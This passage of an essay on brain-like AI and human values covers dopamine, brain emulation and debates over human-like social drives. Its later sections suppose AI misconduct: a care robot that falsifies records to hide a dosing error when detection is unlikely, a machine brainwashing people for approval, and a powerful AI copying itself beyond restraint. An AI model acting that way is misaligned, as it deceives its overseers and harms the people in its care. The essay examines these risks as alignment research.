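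Here the hardware seems to determine the motive, but we can also describe the change as one in what the animal learns. Lim and colleagues propose that the receptor helps the brain connect the reward of mating with the smell of a particular female. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mating is worth 10. A male that credits all of it to females in general will value his partner and a stranger at 10 each. If he credits half of it to his partner's smell, he will still value her at 10 but a stranger at only 5. A programmer could write that rule without simulating vasopressin. The treated males showed no preference for their partners when the researchers gave them a drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor before the 24 hours together, which supports this explanation.

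Adding the receptor did not give meadow voles all of the prairie vole's behavior. Treated males approached pups sooner, but they were no quicker to retrieve them and spent no more time in contact with them. The single gene had a large effect because it acted on circuits for reward and recognition that the animal already had. The same rule would have nothing to act on in a machine without such circuits.

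### Gambling as a side effect

The clearest human case comes from Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine neurons. Doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists, drugs that act directly on dopamine receptors, and some patients then start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues presented a survey of 3,090 patients at a conference, and MDedge reported the following figures from it.

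| Current disorder | Patients taking an agonist | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Any of the four | 17% | 7% |

A survey at a single moment can't show whether the drug or the disorder came first. Corvol and colleagues (2018), in *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, followed 411 patients for up to five years. Among patients without these disorders at the start, they estimated that 51.5% of those who had ever taken a dopamine agonist would develop a disorder within five years, compared with 12.4% of those who never had. Risk was higher with higher doses and with longer treatment, and the disorders gradually went away after patients stopped taking the drug. This pattern makes it likely that the drugs are responsible.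 In an experiment by Riba, Krämer and colleagues (2008), *Dopamine Agonist Increases Risk Taking but Blunts Reward-Related Brain Activity*, healthy volunteers chose riskier lotteries after taking an agonist than after a placebo, which also supports this explanation.

Researchers have several explanations, and each translates the chemistry into a change in how a person learns or what they find rewarding. One is that the drug makes susceptible people learn more from wins than from losses. Suppose a bet wins 10 with a probability of 0.4 and loses 10 with a probability of 0.6, so that it loses 2 on average. A gambler who learns equally from both will come to value the bet at about −2. If wins change his estimate three times as fast as losses, it will settle where the upward and downward corrections balance:

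$$3 \times 0.4 \times (10 - V) = 0.6 \times (V + 10)$$

This gives $V \approx 3.3$. He has had the same wins and losses as anyone else, but the bet now seems worth taking.

Riba and colleagues instead suggest that patients gamble to make up for a blunted response to rewards, since the drug reduced the brain's response to unexpected large wins in the reward system of their volunteers. That would be a change in the reward function rather than in learning. A third possibility is that patients become impatient. *Aberrant striatal firing mediates impulsive decision-making in a mouse model* notes that patients with compulsions prefer immediate rewards and tolerate delay poorly, which amounts to discounting the future more steeply.

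The evidence doesn't yet favour one explanation. A review, *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, finds that medicated patients learn better from positive feedback than from negative, and that unmedicated patients do the reverse. But the drugs don't affect all patients alike. In an experiment by Valerie Voon and colleagues, described in *Disordered gambling*, a dopamine agonist strengthened the brain's prediction-error signal for gains in patients with compulsions and weakened it in other Parkinson's patients.

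The drugs show that a person's motives can change a lot while the rest of the mind stays much the same. A patient may understand the odds perfectly well and keep betting. If a copied brain had the equivalent of the wrong dose, tests of its memory and reasoning might therefore miss the error. The drugs don't show that wanting depends on dopamine itself, since an engineer could make any of these changes in a chip by altering one or two numbers.

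Whittington and Dorrell think few biological details restrict which algorithm a brain can use. They distinguish these from details that only help the algorithm run. A computer's finite memory, for example, limits which programs it can run. The way its silicon is treated during manufacture is vital to the machine but doesn't affect the choice of program. They guess that most of the brain's ion channels, dendrites and supporting cells are like the silicon, but they list exceptions, such as dopamine's role in marking which memories the brain will replay. Their distinction leaves out details that set a quantity in the algorithm without changing the algorithm itself. Dopamine agonists seem to alter such a quantity, so a copy with the right algorithm but the wrong quantities could gamble compulsively.

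### Scale separation

**Whole-brain emulation** would in principle get the quantities right by measuring them in a particular person's brain. Engineers would scan the brain, work out from the scan how each part behaves, and run the resulting model on a computer. They would not need to understand how the brain produces a personality, just as someone can photocopy a page in a language they can't read.

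In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford, 2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom ranked 11 levels of detail at which a brain might be copied.

| Rungs | What the simulation contains |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Functional modules, or brain regions and the connections between them |
| 3 | Groups of neurons and their average activity |
| 4 | Individual neurons that fire, and the state of their synapses |
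| 5 | Electrical details within each neuron, including ion channels |
| 6–7 | Concentrations of chemicals and proteins, and the activity of genes |
| 8–9 | The states of protein complexes and their positions in the cell |
| 10–11 | Single molecules, then quantum effects |

Emulation is practical only if engineers can leave out the detail below some level. Sandberg and Bostrom hoped that brains have **scale separation**, meaning that events at one level depend on the level below only through a few summary quantities. Air has this property, so weather forecasters can work with temperature, pressure and wind and ignore the path of each molecule. If neurons have it too, an emulation can use a cell's voltage and ion channels and leave out the individual proteins. Cao argues that only something very like a neuron could replace a neuron, which is in effect a reason to doubt that the brain has a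 convenient level below which detail can be ignored.

The experts at the workshop behind the roadmap mostly settled on a level around the fifth rung, according to a later forecasting model from the Future of Humanity Institute. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that running a human brain in real time would take about $10^{18}$ operations a second on the fourth rung, $10^{22}$ on the fifth and $10^{25}$ on the sixth.

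The neuroscientist Randal Koene, who took part in that work, later said it should not count as a roadmap. In an interview with MIRI, *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), he objected that the work was almost entirely about recording the brain's structure and did not address system identification, the engineering term for working out what an unknown device does from how it responds. A scan may show that a synapse is large without showing how strongly it acts or how it changes with use. Koene regards this problem as fundamental to choosing the level of detail, because nobody can say which details are safe to ignore until they know which responses the copy has to reproduce.

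A copy meant to share someone's values would have to reproduce many of that person's responses, including the choices they make under stress as well as at rest. To revise its values as the person would, it would also have to change its connections in the right way after each experience, and a scan of a brain at one moment doesn't record the rules for these changes.

### Worm, fly and mouse

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reviewed progress toward emulating the brains of five animals. The table gives approximate neuron counts from the report and what simulations of each nervous system had achieved.

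| Animal | Neurons | Simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Models with simulated bodies reproduce particular behaviours |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Basic brain models |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Whole-brain models reproduce known activity in some circuits |
| Mouse | 70 million | A detailed model of the whole cortex, at rest |
| Human | 86 billion | Runs approaching full size, with very simplified neurons |

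*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the report, compares 12 landmark simulations and finds them strong on connections but weak on tests against behaviour. It identifies the lack of good experimental data, rather than computing power, as the main obstacle. Nobody has recorded every neuron in any animal's brain at once. Another summary, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), suggests that scientists might capture all aspects of a brain with fewer than a million neurons within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars. A mouse has 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and a person has more than a thousand times as many as a mouse.

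The worm shows why a wiring diagram isn't enough. Biologists published a nearly complete diagram of its nervous system in 1986. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* requires more of a true simulation, which should respond to a poke or a light as the real worm would and go on behaving like a worm afterwards. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated a living worm's neurons one at a time and recorded the others. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, partly because worm neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals that drift to cells the neurons don't touch.

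Such chemicals are important to hunger. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of the entire fly brain from its wiring diagram, using very simple neurons. When they switched on the simulated sugar-sensing cells, the model correctly predicted many of the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed. But a real fly's response to sugar depends on when it last ate. In 2012, Hidehiko Inagaki and colleagues found that starvation causes dopamine to make the sugar-sensing cells more responsive. The wiring is the same before and after a meal. Shiu's model didn't include a stomach or this effect of dopamine, so it responded to sugar the same way each time.

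Modellers can add hunger by hand, as Keramati and Gutkin did for thirst with a formula. But no whole-brain simulation seems yet to become hungry because its simulated body is short of food, or to produce any other drive from its body's needs. *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*, from the Allen Institute, describes a neuron-by-neuron model of the whole mouse cortex, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. This model is even further from producing such drives because it doesn't include the hypothalamus, which lies outside the cortex and contains many of the circuits for hunger, thirst and attachment.

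### Does caring require a living body?

The fly's hunger starts in its gut, and some scientists think a copy of the brain alone would always lack something essential. The neurologist Antonio Damasio argues that feelings exist because living things have to keep their internal conditions within narrow limits to survive, a process biologists call homeostasis. In his view, a feeling is how the state of the body appears in the mind, and things matter to an animal because they can go well or badly for its body. If he is right, a program for which nothing can go well or badly would not care about anything.

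Damasio leaves open the possibility that machines could care. In 2019, he and Kingson Man proposed building robots from soft, easily damaged materials with sensors throughout, so that the robots would have to look after themselves. A functionalist can accept most of this, but would say that the regulation is what counts and that a battery or even a simulated body could supply the shortages and the signals. Man and Damasio hoped that a vulnerable robot might extend its concern to others, but vulnerability alone would first give it a motive to protect itself. For example, a care robot motivated to protect its own battery might be less willing to stay with a patient during a power cut.

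People with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed, give us some evidence about which parts of the body a person needs in order to care about things. Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues surveyed such patients in 2011, and 47 of the 65 who rated their happiness said they were happy. They had kept their feelings and preferences, though they couldn't act on them without help. This suggests that an adult can go on caring without moving. It doesn't show that a brain could do so without a heartbeat, hormones or signals from the gut, all of which these patients still had.

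The neuroscientist Anil Seth goes further, suggesting that living matter may be necessary, though for consciousness rather than values. A neuron constantly rebuilds itself, unlike a chip, and Seth doubts that anyone can separate what a brain does from what it is. He thinks experience grows out of how the brain predicts and controls the body that keeps it alive. A simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, and simulating this process might likewise not produce experience.

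Seth argues that a simulated storm makes nothing wet, but functionalists reply that a simulated calculator really does add. A simulation of caring could resemble either one, depending on what we want from it. Feeling distress at a patient's pain might be like wetness. Weighing the patient's pleas for another glass of water against the danger of giving it is more like addition, because the result is a decision, which is equally useful whatever produced it. Someone who wants a machine to choose well can therefore set Seth's argument aside, unless good choices turn out to depend on feeling. On Byrnes's account, they depend on a reward signal that responds to other people's feelings. A machine could have such a signal whether or not the signal felt like anything.

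In *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, including Seth, show how much depends on the choice of level. They extend Marr's scheme to five levels, the two most detailed of which concern the whole organism and its relations with its surroundings. They treat claims about living matter as limits on which materials could produce the organisation a theory requires. Their estimates of the probability that current language models are conscious ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending mostly on which level they assumed to be critical and how they read the evidence.

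The philosopher Paul Thagard objected in 2022 that minds depend on what they are made of, because all real information processing uses energy and the amount depends on the material. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while Fugaku, the computer that simulated a mouse's cortex, draws around 30 million. A functionalist can reply that a copy would still be possible even if it needed much more energy, and that computers keep getting more efficient.

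Energy may matter more for what a system learns, since Whittington and Dorrell think the energy used by firing helps constrain the brain's algorithm. A chip uses energy differently, so a machine learning without that constraint might settle on different representations. But programmers can penalize an artificial network's activity during training. They would then need only a number for the energy that firing uses, and could leave out the metabolism that determines it.

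### The danger of half a copy

Research towards a complete copy would produce incomplete ones along the way. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom worried that neuroscientists working on emulation might learn enough about how the brain thinks for someone to build a powerful AI long before anyone could copy a whole person. This "neuromorphic" AI would have some of the brain's abilities without any human's motives, and its builders might not understand it well enough to give it good ones. Bostrom suspected that it could be worse than either a faithful emulation or an AI designed from scratch.

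The biology gives some support to Byrnes's worry. If a greater variety of cell types makes a part of the brain harder to copy, the cortex's general-purpose learner may be easier to copy than the drives. The Fugaku simulation already started with the cortex, but he would like neuroscientists to leave the cortex's algorithm until last.

But developers of language models built powerful AI without waiting for neuroscience. Keeping the cortex's algorithm obscure therefore protects people less than Bostrom might have expected in 2014, while knowledge of the drives could still be useful for any AI that learns from reward. Their success also changes what emulation would be for. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* considers the hope that emulated people could do a lot of trustworthy human thinking while developers work on more powerful AI. This would help only if the emulations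 arrived in time.

Engineers working to a deadline would be more tempted to make a partial copy. They would probably stop adding detail once the emulation could talk, remember its past and solve problems. Parkinson's patients whose motives change on dopamine agonists can still do all of those things. To find out whether the copy had also kept the person's motives, someone would have to watch for months how it treated people it was supposed to love and how it handled money it could afford to lose.

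## Would a matching system keep human values if it became far more capable?

Suppose a copied brain passed that test and treated its family and its money as the original person would. Its developers could then run it a thousand times faster, enlarge its memory, or put ten thousand copies of it to work together. Nobody has ever judged a person's character under those conditions, because every brain that researchers could copy has developed and lived within ordinary human limits. Even a perfect match would therefore not show how the copy would behave beyond those limits.

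### What Berg's argument guarantees

Berg argues that a complete understanding of the brain's algorithms must include a recipe for a general intelligence "at least as aligned to our values as the typical human brain". He asks what other set of algorithms could guarantee the same.

Typical humans are general intelligences. If engineers can separate the brain's algorithm from its neurons, it is close to a truism that anyone who knew completely how humans work could in principle build another general intelligence. But a typical adult is also the product of a body, a family, and decades among people who could praise her, punish her or leave, so the builder would have to account for all of these. The argument therefore guarantees a human-like mind only in roughly human conditions.

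Berg uses the guarantee to support his view that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) is less likely to be seriously misaligned if it is built like a brain in the relevant ways than if it is unlike any mind we know. He may be right, but the guarantee doesn't establish this, because it applies to systems at the human level and doesn't extend to far more capable ones.

Byrnes makes a more modest version of the argument in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). He reasons that if humans can do things that lead to a good future, then sufficiently human-like machines presumably can too, and if humans can't, the outlook is hopeless whatever anyone builds. The argument requires only that some people have good enough motives, since designers need not reproduce the whole population. But Byrnes concedes that designers may be unable to match people's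 algorithms or life experience perfectly. They would therefore have to know which parts matter.

### Copying only the good parts

"As aligned as a typical human" is a low standard for a very powerful system. Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, objected in a comment on Berg's essay that humans may not be very safe for other humans. Berg replied that he had not meant to call the brain totally aligned.

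Mineault and colleagues concede the point, so they recommend copying only the beneficial traits. They add that using even an exemplary person such as Gandhi as the template would raise hard questions about identity and values. The traits they name include robust perception, cooperation and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe and want). Of these, only cooperation has much to do with motive. Robust perception is useful for any aim, and theory of mind helps a person deceive others as much as care for them.

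Berg doubts that designers can be very selective about which human traits to copy. In *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms* (2022), he suggests that a machine able to love its neighbour may also need to be able to hate whoever kills that neighbour. Byrnes is more hopeful about leaving out spite, because he thinks sympathy for the victims and some planning would be enough to make a machine stand up to a bully.

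Berg's preferred answer is that people can criticise their own motives. Anyone who objects to copying human values is using human moral reasoning to do it, and he thinks this capacity may be the most important one to copy. A machine would certainly need it to revise its values as people do. But the machine could criticise its sympathy as easily as its envy. Berg describes a man who hates reading fiction, wants to be the kind of person who likes it, and forces himself to read. A machine might likewise have kind impulses and wish it didn't. People mostly can't remove such impulses, but a program that could edit itself might do so.

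Copying only some human traits also loses the guarantee. Berg's argument works because whole human minds exist and we know roughly how they behave. We have no such knowledge of a mind with human sympathy but no envy, spite or fatigue, because nobody has met an adult like that.

### Do human limits help to keep people decent?

Steiner's other objection would apply even to a copy of an admirable person. He suspects that our cognitive limits help shape how our concepts and morals develop. He says we might learn to make a human-level brain-like AI trustworthy but never learn to do so for the same design with ten times the resources.

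He doesn't give an example, but one might be a child who finds it simpler to tell the truth because she can't keep track of a dozen lies. After some years, honesty is part of her character. If she could keep track of a million lies, she might never form the habit. A reader of Byrnes's *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) made a similar suggestion, and added that building such limits into an AI wouldn't help for long, because somebody would copy the design and remove them.

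Byrnes replied to Steiner that exceptionally inventive people don't seem to have worse motives than anyone else, and that he didn't see what would go wrong if inventiveness exceeded the human range. He asked whether Steiner would expect his own motives to become malign if he had more time to reflect, more working memory and a longer attention span.

Most people would say no, but the question is about an adult whose character has already formed under the usual limits, while Steiner worries about how character forms. If Byrnes is right about adults and Steiner about children, developers should raise a brain-like AI at human scale and enlarge it afterwards. Byrnes also wondered whether they disagreed at all, since one said the approach might fail and the other said it might succeed.

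Berg reports that intelligence has no meaningful correlation with prosocial behaviour among people, or perhaps a weak positive one, and that young children and even chimpanzees help others struggling with a task. He also invokes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence and its goals can vary independently. But this independence does not ensure that a particular machine will keep its goals as its intelligence grows. On the correlation, a commenter on *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms* pointed out that people differ very little in intelligence compared with the gap between people and a far more capable system.

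Other commenters worried more about power. Human kindness may look the way it does because each of us lives among many others who are about as strong. People treat animals other than pets much worse than they treat one another, and the animals can't stop them. Byrnes makes a related point when he warns against copying human social instincts slavishly, since they have always come with a human body, culture and speed. A capable AI might not depend on others for care, work or forgiveness.

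### Honesty when nobody can catch you

Byrnes went back and forth on this problem for a long time. His *Notes* presents it as an argument between an optimist and a pessimist about Approval Reward, the proposed innate drive that makes it pleasant to be well thought of.

The pessimist's argument starts from Byrnes's own honesty. When Byrnes is tempted to say something untrue, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed. The thought deters him because getting caught is at least possible. A machine with enough power and experience could find lies that nobody would be able to detect.

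A little arithmetic shows how the same drives could produce both results. Say that a machine lies when

$$G > pS + Q$$

where $G$ is what it gains by lying, $p$ is the chance of being caught, $S$ is the shame of being caught, and $Q$ is the discomfort of being a liar whether or not anyone finds out. Suppose a care robot has given its patient the wrong dose. With invented numbers, hiding the mistake is worth 2, the shame is 100, and $Q$ is 0. If the chance of being caught is 5%, the expected shame is 5 and the robot owns up. If a more capable robot can alter the records so well that the chance is 0.1%, the expected shame is 0.1 and it lies.

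According to the pessimist, a machine that wanted admiration might go beyond lying and brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could adore it more.

The optimist replies that approval also produces pride, which doesn't depend on $p$. If $Q$ is 3, the robot owns up however good it is at altering records. Byrnes again uses his own experience as evidence. He would hate to be caught in a lie even by someone who wouldn't mind, but he is hardly bothered by disagreeing in public with someone who will think less of him for it, if he is confident that he is right. So he seems to be protecting his picture of himself as honest and correct more than his reputation. People can also try to live up to figures they can't brainwash, such as Jesus or a cartoon character.

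Byrnes's essay on approval-directed agents explains how such pride could rule out deception. Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex could win Hugh's approval by tricking him into thinking Alex is honest. But Alex has to consider the trick first, and as he does, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it. This makes the plan feel bad, so he drops it.

The pessimist answers that imagined judges need real ones to keep them accurate, because people start to think and behave badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others. The optimist's counterexample is Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for three decades and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. The example is awkward because Lee's government held political opponents for years without trial.

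Byrnes concludes that some motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only with a certain kind of set-up. The inequality above suggests a requirement that the dialogue doesn't discuss. Greater capability raises $G$ as well as lowering $p$. When the robot runs a whole hospital, a successful lie might be worth 50, and a $Q$ of 3 would no longer stop it. Pride would have to grow with the stakes, or work as a veto rather than as one consideration among others.

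### Which drives, and how strong?

Part of the set-up is the balance between drives. Sympathy Reward makes other people's pleasure rewarding, and a very powerful machine with no other drive might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. Byrnes relies on Approval Reward to counter this by making the machine proud of respecting what people want. He infers that some range of strengths in between must work, because extremely weak sympathy would do nothing and extremely strong sympathy would override everything else. His pessimist agrees but says nobody knows where that range is. The range might also shift as the machine becomes more capable. A setting that keeps a human-level machine from drugging its patient against her will may not hold once the machine can slowly change a whole society's opinion of drugs. His optimist answers that a machine with foresight would notice its effect on people's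 norms and would object to it.

The source of the pride matters too. In what Byrnes calls the person-first route, a machine adopts the virtues of people it admires. But seeming honest earns their approval as reliably as being honest, and he suspects it is easier to learn. He prefers a desire-first route, in which pride grows out of something the machine already enjoys. He thinks his own pride in working things out and telling others the truth grew out of his dislike of being confused. This is a guess about his own temperament, and nobody has tried the desire-first route in a machine.

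Designers would also have to decide how long the drives should keep shaping the machine's values. If some signal keeps correcting the machine's sense of good and bad, new technology will eventually produce cases in which the signal is wrong. If the correction stops, the machine's understanding of the world will change until what it learned earlier no longer means the same thing. Byrnes finds both options unacceptable but leans towards continued correction, because people already live that way. If the signal came from people, though, they would need to stay able to correct a machine that might be much better at persuading them than they were at judging it.

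### What power does to people

Psychologists have tested the saying that power corrupts, mostly by giving people control over someone else's money or asking them to recall a time when they had power. The results support only a weaker claim.

Some experiments do support the idea that power corrupts. PsyPost describes one by John Antonakis and colleagues, in which participants were tested for traits such as honesty and then decided how much to pay themselves and their followers. They could take more for themselves by choosing options that left the group as a whole with less. Among 478 people, those with more followers did this more, as did those with more options. In a second study of 240 people, honest participants behaved better at first, but power still affected them over time. Hoeft and Mill let one member of a group punish the others over their contributions to a shared fund, and found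 a great deal of abuse for personal gain whether the punisher had more power or less.

People may also like power for its own sake. In a laboratory experiment reported in *The Allures of Power*, Gidseg (2025) found that many subjects intrinsically valued control over a partner's outcome. A complete copy of a human reward system could therefore include a liking for power, which its designers would not want.

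Other findings have held up less well. In 1972, David Kipnis reported that people given power over workers tried harder to influence them and thought less of them. *Replications of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* found that participants used power in only one of 12 attempts at leadership when they had not been given it, and one of 16 when they had. That is too few to confirm or overturn the original finding. Experiments that ask people to recall having power have had mixed results, and Lammers and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They found that the effects on confidence, disobedience and unethical behaviour depended on how easily the memory came to mind, which varies between groups of participants.

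The broadest evidence is *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 effects from 48 papers and 14,871 people. Overall, a temporary feeling of power had no significant effect on helping, giving or cooperating. Published and unpublished studies gave similar results, so selective publication is unlikely to have hidden an effect. But the effect differed sharply depending on whether other people could see the behaviour. The table shows effects in standard deviations, and a positive number means that power made people more prosocial.

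| Behaviour | Number of effects | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible to others | 10 | 0.75 | 0.32 to 1.17 |
| Private | 13 | −0.37 | −0.76 to 0.02 |
| Not specified | 83 | −0.11 | −0.27 to 0.06 |

This seems to support the pessimist, since powerful people were generous in front of an audience and perhaps a little meaner without one. But the data are less reliable than the averages make them look. Four of the ten visible effects come from two pairs of experiments. In each pair, one experiment was published and the other wasn't, but both had the same group sizes and proportion of women, so Zhu and colleagues may have counted the same two experiments twice. The other six visible effects are all positive, between 0.45 and 1.04. Five of the 13 private effects are listed as negative, but their confidence intervals are centred on the positive number of the same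 size. Most likely, someone reversed the signs of the effects and forgot to reverse the intervals, but the private result depends on those signs being right.

Power also differs from status, which is the respect a person gets from others. Across 132 samples, researchers found that power was associated with more unethical behaviour and status with less. If that pattern is causal, a machine that people respected but could still overrule would be safer than one they obeyed without respecting.

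### Beyond the range of human experiments

Even perfect experiments of this kind would address only a small part of the problem. A student who controls a stranger's earnings for an hour still has an experimenter in the next room and friends who can disapprove of her. Researchers can make $p$ in the inequality small, but not negligible for everything a person does, and they can't make $G$ very large. They also can't give a volunteer ten times the working memory or raise a child who never needed anyone.

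Dictators come closer to the relevant degree of power, but people who seek power and are ruthless enough to keep it may have been unusual to begin with. Dictators also die, and they need guards, who can turn on them. A machine that could run its own defences and copy itself would be free of both restraints.

One commenter on Berg's proposal suggested studying artificial agents instead. Researchers could train agents with human-like social drives alongside others with far more or far less computing power, see whether the more powerful agents stayed considerate towards the weaker ones, and work out how to tune the drives so that they did. They could also test Steiner's suspicion by giving some agents the extra computing power from the start and others only after their habits had formed. The experiment would need a working version of the drives, which nobody has yet. Researchers would also have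 to check how the most powerful agents behaved when those agents had no reason to think anyone was watching.
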